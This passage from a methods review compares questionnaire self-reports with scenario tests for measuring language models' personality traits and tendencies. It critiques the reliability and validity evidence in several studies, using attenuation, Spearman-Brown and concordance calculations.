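Suppose a model scores 40 for extraversion on a questionnaire and 80 on a scenario test. The gap suggests that the tests measure different things or have scales that work differently, but it doesn't show which score is more stable. Either score, or both, could be the same on every run.

Correlations across models have the same limitation. If ρ is the correlation two tests would have without measurement error, and R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities, the expected correlation is

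r = ρ × √(R₁R₂)

If the true correlation (ρ) is 0.5 and the two tests have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the observed correlation (r) is 0.3. Swapping the reliabilities gives the same r, so it's impossible to tell from a low correlation alone which test is less reliable.

A high correlation is more informative because it sets a minimum for the reliability of both tests. If the errors in the two tests are independent, each test must have a reliability of at least r², since neither ρ nor a reliability can exceed 1. A correlation of 0.8 therefore means that both reliabilities are at least 0.64, but it doesn't show which is higher.

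### One vignette per trait

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, giving nine models the Big Five Inventory and five vignettes, one for each trait. In the agreeableness vignette, a housemate uses leftover paint to repaint the respondent's room without asking. The model writes how it would feel and what it would do. GPT-4 and Llama3-70B then rate every reply, including their own, from 1 to 5 for how well it fits the trait.

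The researchers measured consistency on the questionnaire by the standard deviation of a model's ratings within each trait. They credit Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with human-level stability because their standard deviations are low. But on both extraversion and neuroticism, the two models have a mean of exactly 3.00 and a standard deviation of zero, so they must have given the neutral answer to every statement for those traits. GPT-4 looks less consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.50 on openness, but it may simply rate an interest in art differently from a dislike of routine.

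The researchers used only one vignette per trait, so they couldn't measure internal consistency for the vignettes, and they don't report repeated runs. They report only how well the two raters agreed, using a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.86 overall and between 0.667 and 1.0 for individual models. Kappa measures agreement on how to score a reply, so it doesn't show whether the model would write a similar reply again.

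The 0.86 overstates even the reliability of the scoring, because the raters could agree that nearly every model's replies showed little neuroticism and a lot of the other four traits without being able to tell the models apart. All nine models scored 5.0 on conscientiousness, and seven scored 4.0 on extraversion. At least 13 of the 45 published scores end in a half, which means the raters disagreed on them. A kappa calculated from these scores within each trait, so that only differences between models count, is at most about 0.4.

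Li and colleagues emphasise the example of Mixtral-8x7B, which scored 2.14 for extraversion on the questionnaire. They report its vignette score as 5 in the text but 4.0 in the table. A mean of 2.14 is possible only if the model rated seven of the eight extraversion statements, so the comparison is between seven ratings and one story, and it does not show how stable either score is.

### Thirty runs of both formats

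*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses a much better design. Its instrument covers 12 tendencies that matter for chatbots, such as hedging, refusing and giving unrequested detail. Each tendency has 20 self-description items, which the paper calls direct items, and five scenario items. One direct item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", answered on a five-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". A scenario item presents a user's request and four possible responses, scored from 1 to 4.

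This design avoids several differences that complicate the TRAIT comparison. Both kinds of item ask what the model itself would do, and both concern things a chatbot can do. Where possible, the four responses in a scenario begin with the same words, which limits the influence of tone. Every model answered every item 30 times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation, and the software shuffled the scenario options on each run.

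Refusals had almost disappeared in both formats. No model refused more than 0.1% of the items, even though the test also included the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory. But the instructions told models to reply with only a number, and the software retried unreadable replies until it got a usable one. Models from early 2026 will evidently rate themselves when told to reply with a number, but this doesn't show how often they would under looser instructions.

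The main reliability results are for the direct items. Contreras used factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together across models, and kept 100 of the 240 items in five groups. Alpha treats each model as one respondent and uses its average rating over the 30 runs. Cross-run stability is the correlation between the models' scores from the first 15 runs and those from the last 15. The last column estimates the correlation between two single runs, using the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse:

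| Factor | Items | Alpha | 15 runs against 15 | One run against one (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.88 |
| Deference | 26 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.65 |
| Guardedness | 16 | 0.936 | 0.975 | 0.72 |
| Boldness | 10 | 0.930 | 0.992 | 0.89 |
| Verbosity | 19 | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.92 |

The near-perfect stability applies to scores averaged over 15 runs. A single run would give much less reproducible differences between models on deference and guardedness. Deference has the highest alpha but the lowest stability, probably because every model rejects a deferential description of itself. All the deference scores lie between 1.01 and 1.98, so small fluctuations can change the order of the models.

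The alphas are also high partly because of how the items were chosen. With only 25 models, some items will correlate by accident, and selecting items by factor analysis favours those. Recalculating alpha from the last 15 runs gave nearly the same values (0.931 to 0.972), but this is a weaker test than using new models, because the runs come from the same 25 models and any accidental correlations between items would recur.

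Response bias may also contribute. The boldness and verbosity scales kept few reverse-keyed items, and Contreras warns that they are effectively one-sided. Reverse-keyed items made a large difference on the Big Five Inventory, where the same models' alpha for extraversion was 0.167 with all the statements and 0.932 with only the forward-keyed ones. Alpha for the other four traits was between 0.631 and 0.797.

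Scores from direct items and scenarios on the same tendency had an average correlation of −0.067 across the models, so the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders. Random sampling is unlikely to explain this. Each scenario score averages 150 answers (five scenarios, 30 runs each), and answers between 1 and 4 can't have a standard deviation above 1.5, so the standard error is at most 0.12 points. That is too small to hide a strong relationship unless the models had almost identical scenario scores.

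The small number of scenarios is a more plausible problem. If scenarios for the same tendency had an average correlation of 0.1, five of them would have an alpha of 0.36, compared with 0.69 for twenty. But both formats could also be reliable and measure different things, which is closer to Contreras's interpretation. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The direct items were highly reliable but not valid. When 151 people rated a sample of the models' replies to ordinary requests, the self-description scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with those ratings.

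### Five runs against one

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found much better agreement between scenarios and self-descriptions. It tested simulated users, which are models instructed to act as a particular person. Of the personas, 75 are based on well-known real and fictional people from the Personality Database, a website where visitors vote on personalities, and 200 are based on conversations from two public chat collections, WildChat and LMSYS. Four models played each persona.

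The test covers six narrow traits, or facets, from the Big Five Inventory-2: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. Each persona answered in three formats, and the researchers repeated a different part of the procedure in each:

| Format | Items | Repetition | Correlation with self-description: Personality Database | WildChat | LMSYS |
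|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 18 | Median of five runs | – | – | – |
| Scenarios with fixed options | 30 | One run | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Open-ended questions | 18 | One answer, mean of three ratings | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

If errors in the two formats were independent, the scenario correlations would imply reliabilities of at least 0.64, 0.62 and 0.48 for both scenarios and self-descriptions. The errors probably aren't fully independent, because the same model answers both kinds of item from the same persona description, so a general habit, such as preferring moderate answers, could affect both.

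Direct evidence of stability exists only for self-description. Across 9,000 facet scores for the Personality Database personas, the five runs gave identical scores 61% of the time. In 78%, the highest and lowest scores differed by no more than a third of a point, which is the effect of changing one of the three ratings by one point. The largest difference was 2.67 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

The low temperatures (0.15 to 0.25) favour this kind of stability. The researchers also shuffled the statements between runs, but they count 90 separate calls for five runs of 18 statements. If each call contained only one statement and no earlier answers, shuffling could not have affected the results, and the spread would reflect only sampling.

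Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figures for scenarios, since each persona answered each scenario only once. For the open-ended questions, they had the judge model rate each answer three times. This reduces errors in judging but does not show whether the persona would write a similar answer again.

This unequal repetition can make the format with more runs look better than an equally good one. Suppose that a single run of either format has a reliability of 0.60, and that both would correlate at 0.70 with an outside measure if there were no noise. Averaging five runs of one format raises its reliability to 5 × 0.60 / (1 + 4 × 0.60) = 0.88. Its expected correlation with the outside measure is then 0.70 × √0.88 = 0.66, compared with 0.70 × √0.60 = 0.54 for the format run once.

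The actual difference was smaller but in the same direction. Self-descriptions correlated with the votes on the Personality Database at 0.62 on average, scenarios at 0.57 and open-ended answers at 0.52. Unequal repetition could explain the whole gap between self-descriptions and scenarios if a single run of each had a reliability of about 0.81. The self-descriptions were probably more reliable than that. At a reliability of 0.95, five runs would raise a correlation by only 2%, so repetition would explain little of the gap if the scenarios were equally reliable, but the experiment has no figure for the scenarios' reliability.

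The number of items has the opposite effect. Each facet has five scenarios but only three statements, so an unusual item affects the scenario score less. Running the same three statements five times doesn't make up for having fewer items.

Two tests can also rank personas similarly but give them different scores. For assertiveness in the WildChat personas, the correlation between scenarios and self-description was 0.75, but Lin's concordance coefficient, which is also lowered by differences in average and spread, was only 0.43. A scenario test that always scored every persona one point lower than self-description did would have poor concordance even if its scores were perfectly stable.

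The correlations are about 0.8 here but about zero in the 25-model experiment, partly because personas differ from one another much more than ordinary chatbots do. Wider differences between respondents raise a correlation even if no single score is more stable, as with the police officers' intraclass correlations. Smaller differences between models can therefore weaken the correlation, but they would not by themselves reduce it to zero.

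How closely the two formats agree also depends on how the persona is described. For the Personality Database personas, the average correlation between a persona's profile across the six facets and its self-description was 0.74 when the model received only quotations from the person, and 0.92 when it received the trait levels outright. In the second case, both formats largely test whether the model can apply the same instruction.

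### Recognisable traits and shared conversations

Models may answer self-description items consistently because they recognise which trait is being tested. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities they assigned to prepared replies to real user queries. Earlier human ratings linked the replies to traits and values. The models rated questionnaire items on the same trait similarly, but this consistency disappeared in the reply probabilities. Their questionnaire answers also became less consistent when the researchers reworded the items to make the trait less obvious.

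The trait being measured is usually harder to identify in a scenario than in a statement like "I am talkative." This could explain lower internal consistency in a scenario test, which would then not mean that the test is a worse measure. The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly, because the reply probabilities are not answers to a scenario test.

Song and colleagues also provide data on parallel forms of a questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and its 10-item version. The two forms ranked a model's five traits similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. Some of this agreement is expected because the short form is an abridgement of the long one. The correlation for individual models ranged from 0.21 to 1.00, but with only five traits to rank, switching the positions of two can change it considerably.

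Researchers also have to keep the two formats in separate conversations. Otherwise, a model's scenario answers may match its questionnaire ratings only because the model is continuing the same text. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and then gave them behavioural tasks. When both were in one conversation, the average correlation between stated intentions and behaviour was 0.40 on three of the four tasks. In separate conversations, the relationship weakened for most models and collapsed for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion.

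Across separate conversations, the models' behaviour was almost perfectly consistent for implicit bias, partly consistent for honesty and not at all consistent for sycophancy. A test whose scenarios are mostly of one kind could therefore seem much more or less reliable than scenario tests in general. Personas made the models' self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those self-reports, so a comparison that uses only personas may favour self-description.

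### Requirements for a fair comparison

To isolate the effect of concreteness, researchers would need to match the two formats in several ways:

- Content: each source item should produce one abstract item and one concrete item, both about the model or both about a user, with equally recognisable traits.
- Answers: both items should have the same number of options, with the High option first equally often.
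- Repetition: both formats need the same number of runs, the same temperature and a new conversation for each item. Reliability should come from single runs before any averaging.
- Changes: the researchers should reorder options, change instructions and paraphrase a similar share of the text in both formats.
- Scoring: they should report changed answers relative to chance, changes in the trait score, and every reply they could not score.

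They would also need many unrelated models. TRAIT was 6.5 points less sensitive to option order than the yes-or-no statements were, but the margin of error across eight models was 19 points. If other models vary as much, reducing the margin to 6.5 points would take about 50 models.

None of the studies that compared concrete situations with self-descriptions kept the answer format constant:

| Study | Traits | Models | Answer format | Repetition | Main reliability figures |
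|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (TRAIT) | Same | Same | Different | Same | Both formats |
| Yost and colleagues (police officers) | Same | Same | Different | Not stated for the questionnaire | Scenarios |
| Li and colleagues | Same | Same | Different | Not stated | A different measure for each format |
| Contreras | Same | Same | Different | Same | Self-descriptions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same | Same | Different | Different | Self-descriptions |
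| Song and colleagues | Same | Same | Different | Different | Item consistency for both methods |

Contreras has released all the responses, including 30 runs of the 60 scenarios, so anyone could calculate some of the missing figures without a new experiment. These include the run-to-run stability of the scenarios and how the scenarios' alpha compares with that of random sets of five direct items. The different answer scales would still complicate the comparison, but the models, the number of items and the number of runs would be the same.
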